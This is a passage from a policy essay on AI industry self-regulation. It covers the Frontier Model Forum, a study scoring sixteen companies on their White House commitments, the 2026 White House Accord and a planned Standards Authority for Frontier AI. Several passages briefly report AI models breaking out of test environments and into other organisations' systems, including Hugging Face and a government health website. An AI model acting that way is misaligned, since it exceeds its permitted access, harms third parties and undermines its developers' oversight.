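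A badge with several levels lets a body withhold recognition from a member without expelling it. The Athena Swan scheme gives universities bronze, silver or gold awards for their work on gender equality, and its organisers can refuse a university a gold award without removing it from the scheme. An AI body could downgrade a developer that missed an audit, which would be easier than expelling a company that supplied a large part of its budget. The downgrade would matter only if customers, insurers or governments paid attention to the levels.

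### What evidence would separate the two views?

Researchers would need to follow a group of associations for several years and record how much each earned from services, which of those services members could buy elsewhere, and how it dealt with members that broke its rules. If selling services weakens discipline, associations should act against fewer known breaches as their income from services grows. They should also be more lenient with members that spend a lot on services than with members that commit similar breaches but spend little.

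If services strengthen discipline, compliance should improve when an association introduces a valuable benefit only for compliant members, and worsen when a commercial rival starts to offer the same benefit. The rival's arrival would be an especially useful test because the benefit would become easier to replace while the association's rules and members stayed much the same.

Researchers need a measure of compliance that does not come from the association, because counting expulsions is not enough. An association may expel nobody because it fears losing clients, or because the threat of expulsion makes every member comply. Studies of Responsible Care had an independent measure in the government's data on toxic emissions.

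As a first comparison, researchers could use the British database, which covers both services and codes of conduct, to check whether organisations that provide more services are less likely to have disciplinary provisions. But this would show only which rules exist on paper, and large organisations might have more services and more rules simply because of their size. A stronger test would use records of complaints and how the organisations handled them.

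### What AI bodies share, reserve and sell

AI bodies already provide both collective and selective goods. The table covers the main examples from the four bodies compared earlier.

| Body | Open to outsiders | Reserved for members |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Published briefs, and some of the research that its AI Safety Fund supports | Exchange of information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities |
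| Partnership on AI | Published guidance and reports | A say in its work through the partner community |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Shared protocols and public technical meetings | Early access to initiatives and reports, and meetings with leaders, for gold members |
| Appia Foundation | Terms of access to its planned specifications not announced | Not announced |

The records do not show a shift towards selling services. The Agentic AI Foundation's gold members do pay for privileges, but as part of a membership package, not as separate services.

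The Partnership on AI has started to pay more attention to companies that use AI. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes an Enterprise AI Steering Committee that guides responsible use of AI in businesses and other organisations, and includes praise for the committee from an executive at the software company Salesforce. This work could grow into a consulting business, but the report does not list any paid service.

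The Partnership on AI also publishes its past tax returns. US charities must report income from services separately from contributions on these forms, so the returns should show any move towards selling services over time. The Agentic AI Foundation and the Appia Foundation are too new to show a trend.

Judging by the history of employers' associations, the Agentic AI Foundation is the most likely of the four to expand its services. It has hundreds of members with little in common, many of them small. The Frontier Model Forum's six members have their own lawyers, testers and security staff, so they have little need for ordinary services. They may still value information about attacks on one another's models, because no consultant has it.

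Appia may separate writing standards from selling services, because it plans to write the criteria while firms such as Nemko sell the assessments. If Appia earned nothing from individual assessments, it would have less reason to make its criteria easy for paying clients. The assessors could still compete for customers by being lenient, so Appia would need some way to check their work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same problem if it certified auditors.

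Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, could take any of these forms. A body might publish the questions for everyone, let only members see detailed results, or charge each developer for a private test. Publishing the questions would help the most companies, but developers could train their models on the answers. A secret test would be harder to cheat on, and the body could restrict access to it.

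Withholding a safety service can also make people less safe. If the Frontier Model Forum stopped sharing warnings with a member that broke its commitments, that member might leave a known weakness in its models unfixed. The other five companies would probably also stop receiving that member's warnings. A body could avoid this by continuing to share urgent safety information with every developer and withholding a commercial benefit instead, such as a certificate that helps sell the product.

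## Have AI companies in shared bodies kept their shared commitments?

A body can withhold a benefit from a member that breaks a promise only if it finds out about the breach. The most detailed evidence on broken promises by AI companies comes from the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

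This could mean a small, uniform body makes its members behave better. But the Forum might have admitted companies that would have scored well anyway, or its members might just publish more about what they do.

### How the researchers scored 16 companies

Wang and colleagues divided the companies' eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the commitment to research risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

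The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

The average score was 53 per cent. The table groups the companies by when they signed and whether they belonged to the Forum.

| Group | Scores (per cent) | Average |
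|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, in the Forum | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67 | 74 |
| Signed July 2023, not in the Forum | Inflection 37 | 37 |
| Signed September 2023, not in the Forum | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| Signed July 2024, not in the Forum | Apple 13 | 13 |

The ten companies outside the Forum averaged 41 per cent, about 34 points less than the members. The gap varied a good deal between commitments. The next table adds up the individual scores to show how many of the available points each group earned.

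| Commitment | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 67% | 17% |
| Share information about risks | 83% | 35% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 44% | 10% |
| Research risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 81% | 54% |
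| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 88% |

Companies got some of these points by default. Seven of the ten companies outside the Forum got full points for marking AI-generated content because their main models did not produce sound or images. Palantir was the only company outside the Forum to get points for protecting model weights, and it got them because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Without Palantir's points, the average for weight security across all 16 companies falls from 23 per cent to 17 per cent, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

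### Explanations that the scores make unlikely

Chance is a poor explanation for the members' high scores. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, the six members would fill the top six places in only about one in 8,000 random rankings.

The scoring method doesn't explain the gap either. It slightly favoured members by giving each of them two of the 30 points, both for sharing information, for belonging to the Forum. But the default points for marking content mostly went to other companies. Without the two information-sharing indicators and the four on marking content, members average 68 per cent and the others 35 per cent, so the gap is almost unchanged.

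Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because Apple could easily have afforded every practice on the list but came last. Anthropic and OpenAI, both far smaller, took the top two places.

Forum membership is harder to separate from the date of signing, because all six members signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company that signed then, scored 37 per cent, less than the average for the companies that signed two months later. This suggests that signing early was not enough to produce a high score, although one start-up is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues also doubt that the extra time made much difference, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring.

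### Explanations that the scores leave open

The Forum's members might have scored just as well if it had never existed, because it may have selected companies that were already careful. It requires applicants to publish safety guidelines and support safety research, and the researchers gave points for similar things.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after they signed the commitments. If membership improves a company's behaviour, their scores should have risen after they joined. At the end of 2024 they scored 67 per cent each, while the four founding members averaged 78 per cent. The gap could mean that seven months of membership was too short to have much effect, or that Amazon and Meta were less careful to begin with. Researchers could learn more by scoring the two companies again using only documents from before May 2024.

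The commitments may also have suited frontier developers better than other companies. Companies that train the most capable models have much more reason than companies that mainly sell business software to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking essentially the same things of companies with very different businesses.

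The gap is particularly wide for red-teaming, which is close to the Forum's own work on safety testing. The Forum may have helped its members test their models, or frontier developers may test their models more thoroughly whether or not they belong to a forum. Every member was a large AI developer, so we cannot separate these explanations using the scores.

The most serious limitation is that the scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could also lose points for good conduct it didn't disclose, for example if it guarded its model weights well but kept its methods secret to avoid helping thieves.

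Membership might improve disclosure without changing much else. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, which could help its members write better documents whether or not they test their models more carefully. AI researchers have no independent record of conduct for all 16 companies comparable to the emissions data used in studies of Responsible Care.

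OpenAI had the highest overall score and full marks for red-teaming, but in the summer of 2026 a model it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that a company can publish a lot about its safety work and still lose control of a model, though one incident about 18 months after the scoring does not prove that the score was wrong.

### Did members meet a common standard?

The members' average score was high, but their individual scores varied widely. Only 13 of the 30 indicators were met by all six. Companies could meet three of those 13 just by belonging to a body that shares information, either the Forum itself or a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

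The members differed even on matters close to the Forum's purpose. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting employees who might steal its models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Microsoft, a founding member, got no point for reporting safety evaluations, because its Phi-4 model report gave no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

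The differences among the Forum's members suggest that similar companies can belong to the same safety body without adopting the same practices. If the Forum had enforced a common standard on these matters, its members would probably have differed less. But it never claimed to enforce the White House commitments, so the differences are not evidence that it tried and failed.

### Who responds when a company falls short?

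No one was responsible for deciding whether a company had broken its commitments to the White House, and Wang and colleagues note that the government created no mechanism to monitor compliance. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration's work with companies as steps to take while it moved towards regulation. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the voluntary commitments remained, still unmonitored.

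Companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 signers included all six Forum members and a much wider range of other developers, such as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said they had also committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

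The promise to publish is easy to check, and Anthropic had to do little to keep it because it had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check because each company judges for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough. A developer could release a model that its competitors considered reckless and still say it had kept its promise.

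In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A promise to pause alone is hard to keep while competitors carry on, as collective action theory would predict. The decision did not clearly breach the Seoul commitments, which never defined how much risk was too much.

The decision did attract criticism. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement cited it among their reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, could embarrass Anthropic but had no power to penalise it.

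The Forum has no published disciplinary procedure. It may have discussed Anthropic's decision or the Hugging Face break-in in private, and if so, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone pressured Anthropic or OpenAI.

The US government's response to the incidents of 2026 is more visible. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that, after a series of cybersecurity breaches by AI agents, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating whether several leading AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, which no voluntary association can do.

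### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next set of shared commitments was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" accord signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

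The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company makes four commitments:

1. To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
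2. To give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. To work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment of the controls.
4. To appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, though as competitors they have to stay within antitrust law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not yet establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. One company could hire a demanding auditor to search for dangerous behaviour while another hired a lenient one to check paperwork, and both would have kept the third commitment.

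Only four of the six Forum members signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Shared membership evidently did not lead the six companies to take the same position on an outside pledge. Whether a company signed is also not a reliable guide to how open it is, since Microsoft and Amazon both scored higher on the 2023 commitments than Nvidia, which signed.

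MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the Accord sets no consequences for breaches, and Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

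### Deadlines without penalties

The original text gave no dates. On December 3, 2026, the six companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five steps:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
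| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Accounts differ on how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the dates as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

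At least some of these steps would be easier to score than the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the company making them and allow the public to verify them. Hiring an auditor by a certain date is precise, but having "minimum internal standards" is not, because each company can write its own.

Public verification is the weakest part of the Accord. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the published terms do not require that anyone else see them. By February 2027, outsiders may know whether each company has hired an auditor without knowing what the auditor found. Every signer could then get full marks for hiring an auditor in a study like the one of the 2023 commitments, even if the auditors had found serious problems.

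Existing law might give the promises some force. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its models, the FTC could try to treat the statement as a deceptive practice. This would discourage false claims about audits but not weak audits, and a company could avoid the risk by saying very little.

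The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that companies issued with King Charles in December, are even harder to check. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after two months of negotiation. The signers agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. LaCasse reports that Microsoft also signed these broad principles. About two months earlier, it had declined to sign the Accord, which includes a more specific promise of an outside audit.

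## Can a body founded by the largest AI companies bind the rest?

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and write its own internal standards. Three of its six signers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could write common standards. By early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch or published any membership rules or penalties.

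### How a federal plan became a private one

The idea came from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published in July 2026 while running Google DeepMind. He gave up that role in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The framework proposed a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly pay for. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let others download and change their models.

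The body would set minimum scores on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reached them would count as "frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the public could download it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

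A developer that ignored the rules during the voluntary stage would lose little beyond the prestige that Hassabis expected the "frontier" label to carry. In the compulsory stage, ignoring them would shut it out of the US market, so the rules would also bind companies that had never agreed to them.

Hassabis had discussed the plan with almost every major lab in advance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), and rivals quickly praised it. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey among the plan's supporters. Elon Musk called it a good starting point, although TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that his company xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum.

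Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured a stronger body: a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal three days after Hassabis published his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the White House proposal. Officials later drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled.

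Accounts differ on the reason for the delay. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both summarise the same reporting by The Information, and both may be right, since the executives' opposition could have made officials reluctant to back the plan.

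The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies were already in discussions before September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. Nine days later, news came that the three would go ahead without government oversight.

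The private plan therefore keeps the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal but lacks the government mandate that was supposed to make the tests compulsory. Without government action, the companies' agreement can't bind anyone else, but the White House wants them to agree before it acts.

### What the authority would do

The working group has four main functions in mind, according to 李:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
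- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The group has not decided whether the authority should also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up and would like the authority to add its own tests. Nobody has settled how the center and the authority would divide the work.

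Most of these functions could be useful without any power to punish. Auditors need agreed criteria no matter who hires them. A common definition of a safety promise would also make breaches easier to spot, and the difficulty of spotting them was a serious problem with the 2023 White House commitments.

Incident reporting is harder to run on a voluntary basis because developers have to reveal something embarrassing. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate after one of the company's agents infiltrated a government health website, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). If members can stay silent without consequences, the authority's records may omit the most serious incidents.

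The authority's staff might have more influence than the staff of a typical trade association. Reported candidates for its leadership include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group has also considered Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, as a scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on the list. A leader of this standing could take a complaint directly to a company's chief executive, but would still need a way to respond if the chief executive ignored it.

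### Is it better to have three founders or the whole industry?

A body of three similar founders could probably agree on a norm sooner than one that also included chip makers, open-source developers and Chinese labs, but the norm would not make anyone else's models safer.

A strict norm that binds only the founders can reduce harm more than a weaker norm that binds every developer. Suppose the founders' models account for 60 per cent of the expected harm from frontier AI. A strict norm that cuts the harm from those models by 80 per cent would reduce the total by 48 per cent, which is more than a weaker norm would achieve if every developer accepted it and it cut total harm by 30 per cent. With these reductions, the strict norm does better as long as the founders account for more than 37.5 per cent of the harm.

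The founders' share of the harm might change. If strict tests delayed each of their releases by a month, some customers would move to developers outside the body, and some of the danger would move with them. The founders might then weaken their tests to win those customers back.

No one has measured these shares, but the companies outside the founding group are not obviously safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta, like OpenAI, has disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

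Meta and many open-source developers are unlikely to be in the authority's first round of assessments, according to 李, though its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, but under the private plan Meta could reach the threshold and still decline to be assessed. Under Hassabis's original plan, the government would have enforced the definition of a frontier model.

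Inviting these companies to join would widen the authority's coverage but bring in members with opposed interests. For example, a rule might require developers to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI can comply by switching off access to its servers, but a developer that publishes its model weights can't withdraw the copies people already have on their own computers. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to use it. A body with both kinds of developer would have to drop the rule, exempt the open-source developers or lose them as members.

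One compromise would be to set different rules for different ways of releasing a model. Open-source developers might face stricter tests before release because they cannot recall a model afterwards, while closed developers might have to keep monitoring theirs. This would be defensible on safety grounds, but open-source developers might reasonably distrust rules that their commercial rivals wrote and that burden them more.

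Chinese developers are the hardest to include. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how a US body would compel companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit their models. It adds that Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, thinks security comes from broad access to AI rather than from technical barriers. If Tang is right, even a well-run system of pre-release checks would be a mistake. Making the body more prestigious is unlikely to persuade a company that disagrees with the purpose of the checks.

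Some companies seem to accept that a private body cannot solve this problem alone. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped draft the Dumfries House Principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that, under these principles, red lines on bioweapons and self-replicating AI should require international agreement.

### Why Meta and Nvidia object

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, without a private or public body in charge. According to Freedom Bunker, Huang made a similar argument in September, saying that each company is responsible for safe deployment and opposing a coordinated pause.

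There is a reasonable case for their position. A company knows its own models better than a committee does, and different models may need different safeguards. If every developer used the same test, a flaw in it could cause them all to miss the same danger. A shared standard also gives a company an excuse after an accident, and that excuse may have weakened chemical companies' incentives under Responsible Care.

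The argument works best when a company is the one harmed by its own mistakes. But when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the direct victim was another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. Individual responsibility would protect outsiders only if courts or regulators made developers pay for the harm they caused. Meta's position, as ETV Bharat describes it, gives regulators little role.

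Days after rejecting a coordinated pause, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that if labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". He seems to object more to competitors slowing down together than to the idea of someone having to stop a dangerous lab.

Commercial interests may also play a part, though they don't show which side is right. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, so an industry-wide slowdown could reduce its sales even if it improved every customer's safety. The founders also have a commercial interest, because a common standard would impose on Meta some of the costs they already bear.

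The two sides are closer in practice than these statements suggest. Meta already exchanges information about dangerous capabilities with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the Frontier Model Forum. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House Accord, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Yet the Accord also fits their view of responsibility, since it makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports, and creates no body that could overrule a company. Meta and Nvidia may therefore be willing to discuss common standards as long as they can decide for themselves whether to follow them.

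### Could safety standards keep competitors out?

Smaller companies worry instead that the founders could use safety standards to protect their lead, which was the concern behind Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel. 李 reports a similar fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would struggle to help write its standards.

A standard can hurt small companies even if everyone faces the same rules. If testing a frontier model costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A delay can also do more harm to a company that is trying to catch up. If a small developer's model would lead the market for two months before a larger rival overtook it, a 30-day review would use up half of that time.

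Hassabis tried to limit this problem by exempting models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. The exemption protects small companies far behind the leaders, but not the few about to catch up, whom the leaders have most reason to fear.

Hassabis's plan for writing the tests creates another advantage for the leaders. The body would first develop tests in consultation with the frontier labs and only later write its own secret ones. A newcomer could therefore face tests that its competitors had helped design. Hassabis was aware of part of this problem, since he proposed the secret tests partly to stop developers from training their models to pass.

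The US government has already given small developers some reason for suspicion. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Companies that were at the meeting can start preparing for the rules before other companies have seen them.

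None of this proves that the founders want to exclude anyone. The authority has no standards yet, so nobody can check whether they are stricter than safety requires. Its early decisions should provide some evidence. The accusation would be harder to sustain if the authority published its draft tests for comment, charged small developers less and gave open-source developers seats on its board, as Hassabis suggested. It would be more convincing if the authority set a threshold that covered every close competitor but none of the founders' own cheaper models.

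### How a norm could reach companies that never join

Customers, insurers and cloud platforms could put pressure on companies outside the authority. For example, a government department might refuse to buy any model that had not passed the authority's tests, which would affect every developer that wanted the contract. But a purchasing rule has no effect on a model that people download for free, and most private buyers worry more about errors in their own work than about bioweapons.

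Insurers could ask for the same test results before agreeing to cover a developer. In the nuclear industry, this helped make a private institute's inspections matter. The pressure would be strongest on a small AI company whose customers required it to have insurance. Meta is rich enough to bear most losses itself, so an insurer would have much less influence over it.

Cloud companies have more direct power because many developers rent computers from them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which work together in the Frontier Model Forum, all run large cloud businesses. If all three refused to host models that had failed the authority's tests, many start-ups would have to comply, as would companies that offer open-source models on rented computers. However, this would not stop Meta, which has its own data centres, or a Chinese lab that uses Chinese ones. Cloud providers that cut off their own competitors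 would also risk an antitrust case.

Certifying auditors might be the authority's best chance of influencing companies that refuse to join. Under the Accord, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors, as the authority's founders have. If the White House asked for auditors that the authority had certified, Meta would have to meet the authority's criteria without joining.

Timing makes this harder because the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but the authority may not launch until 2027. The first audits could therefore begin before anyone has agreed on how to do them. The authority would then have to decide whether to certify firms its founders were already paying, and it could be tempted to write criteria those firms already met.

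The US government could also give the tests some force without passing a law. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the wide release of new models in 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration. Hassabis called such ad hoc arrangements unsustainable. If officials agreed not to intervene against a model that had passed the authority's tests, even an unwilling developer might submit its models to avoid an unpredictable delay. This would work only while developers believed the government might otherwise intervene.

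Law has the widest reach, since it can apply to every company that does business in a country. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the authority's norms came to count as an industry consensus, a large developer outside the authority would have to explain how it dealt with them. The Act does not require developers to adopt any particular norm, so the main effect would be to make that developer's approach public.

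Australia plans to go further. On November 10, 2026, its government announced mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that want to operate there. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a bill, a start date or the thresholds for which companies the law would cover.

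Several of these duties match the authority's planned functions. If the Australian regulator accepted the authority's incident reports and the auditors it certified, three American companies would in effect have written part of the rules for everyone selling frontier AI in Australia. The regulator would save a lot of technical work, but it would have to check that the standards were strict enough and be willing to replace them if the founders later weakened them.

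Even a law is hard to enforce when a model is already public. A government can forbid companies to sell or host the model, and can punish a developer that has staff or assets in the country. It has much less power over a foreign developer that has neither, or over a person who runs the model at home. A private body that relied on such a law would have the same limits.

### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

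US antitrust law also limits how the founders can agree with one another, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly supported slower development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

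The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because rivals can reach the same opinion independently. Public statements alone may not be enough proof. Both the Accord and the planned authority involve regular private meetings, which would at least give the companies an opportunity to agree. President Trump's signature on the Accord does not make everything the companies discuss under it lawful.

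Some of the authority's work carries much less legal risk than the rest. A common test for bioweapon risks can leave every developer free to choose its own release date, whereas an agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before March restricts what customers can buy. Hassabis's proposal included both common testing and a slowdown that the body could organise among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. The functions that The Information reported for the private authority do not include a slowdown.

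Punishment is risky too. If Google and OpenAI jointly cut off a developer that had failed a test, the developer could argue that they were using safety as a pretext to damage a competitor. The Supreme Court's decision against Allied Tube, the steel company that packed a vote on plastic conduit, means the companies could not count on antitrust immunity just because they hoped the government would later adopt their standard. Clear rules, published evidence and an independent decision-maker would help them defend an exclusion, but a law authorising it would help more.

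Company leaders disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Each view is reasonable for some kinds of work. Companies can probably develop a test together under existing law, but a lawyer would worry much more about a joint decision to delay products.

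In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which meetings and agreements they were unlikely to challenge, and could revise it as they learned more. However, guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. A waiver written into law could stop them, but if Congress made it too broad, it might also protect an agreement to keep out a competitor.

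Federal supervision would have made it easier for the founders to bind other companies, as it does for FINRA. Without it, the founders have less power over outsiders and face more legal risk when they try to discipline one another.

### Why critics doubt self-regulation

According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it that month. An obvious reason for doubt is that the companies writing the tests also profit from passing them. Three founders would find it awkward to fail one another's models, especially knowing that their own would be tested too.

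According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was concerned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it can solve the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, so they need to explain what a second body would do that the first could not. Certifying auditors and testing models directly would be real additions, unlike another series of voluntary guides.

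A private body could also make legislation less likely. A politician who does not want to regulate AI could point to it as evidence that the industry is handling the problem. Trump has already told AI companies to police themselves.

The labs can fairly reply that they asked for government involvement first. Like Hassabis and Amodei, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulator, ETV Bharat reports. When the federal plan stalled, the companies could either start without the government or wait for it to reconsider.

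Starting early has some practical value. Hassabis wanted the tests shown to work before they became compulsory, because a bad test with legal force could block safe models and let dangerous ones through. A year of voluntary testing would give a future regulator results to study and trained auditors to hire. It would also show which tests the founders found inconvenient, if the authority published the results.

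This reply is convincing only if the founders keep supporting a law after the authority opens. They could commit in the authority's founding documents to hand over its tests and data to a public regulator, and to accept that regulator's decisions about their own models. They would give up little by promising this now, while the United States has no such regulator, but abandoning the promise later would be embarrassing.
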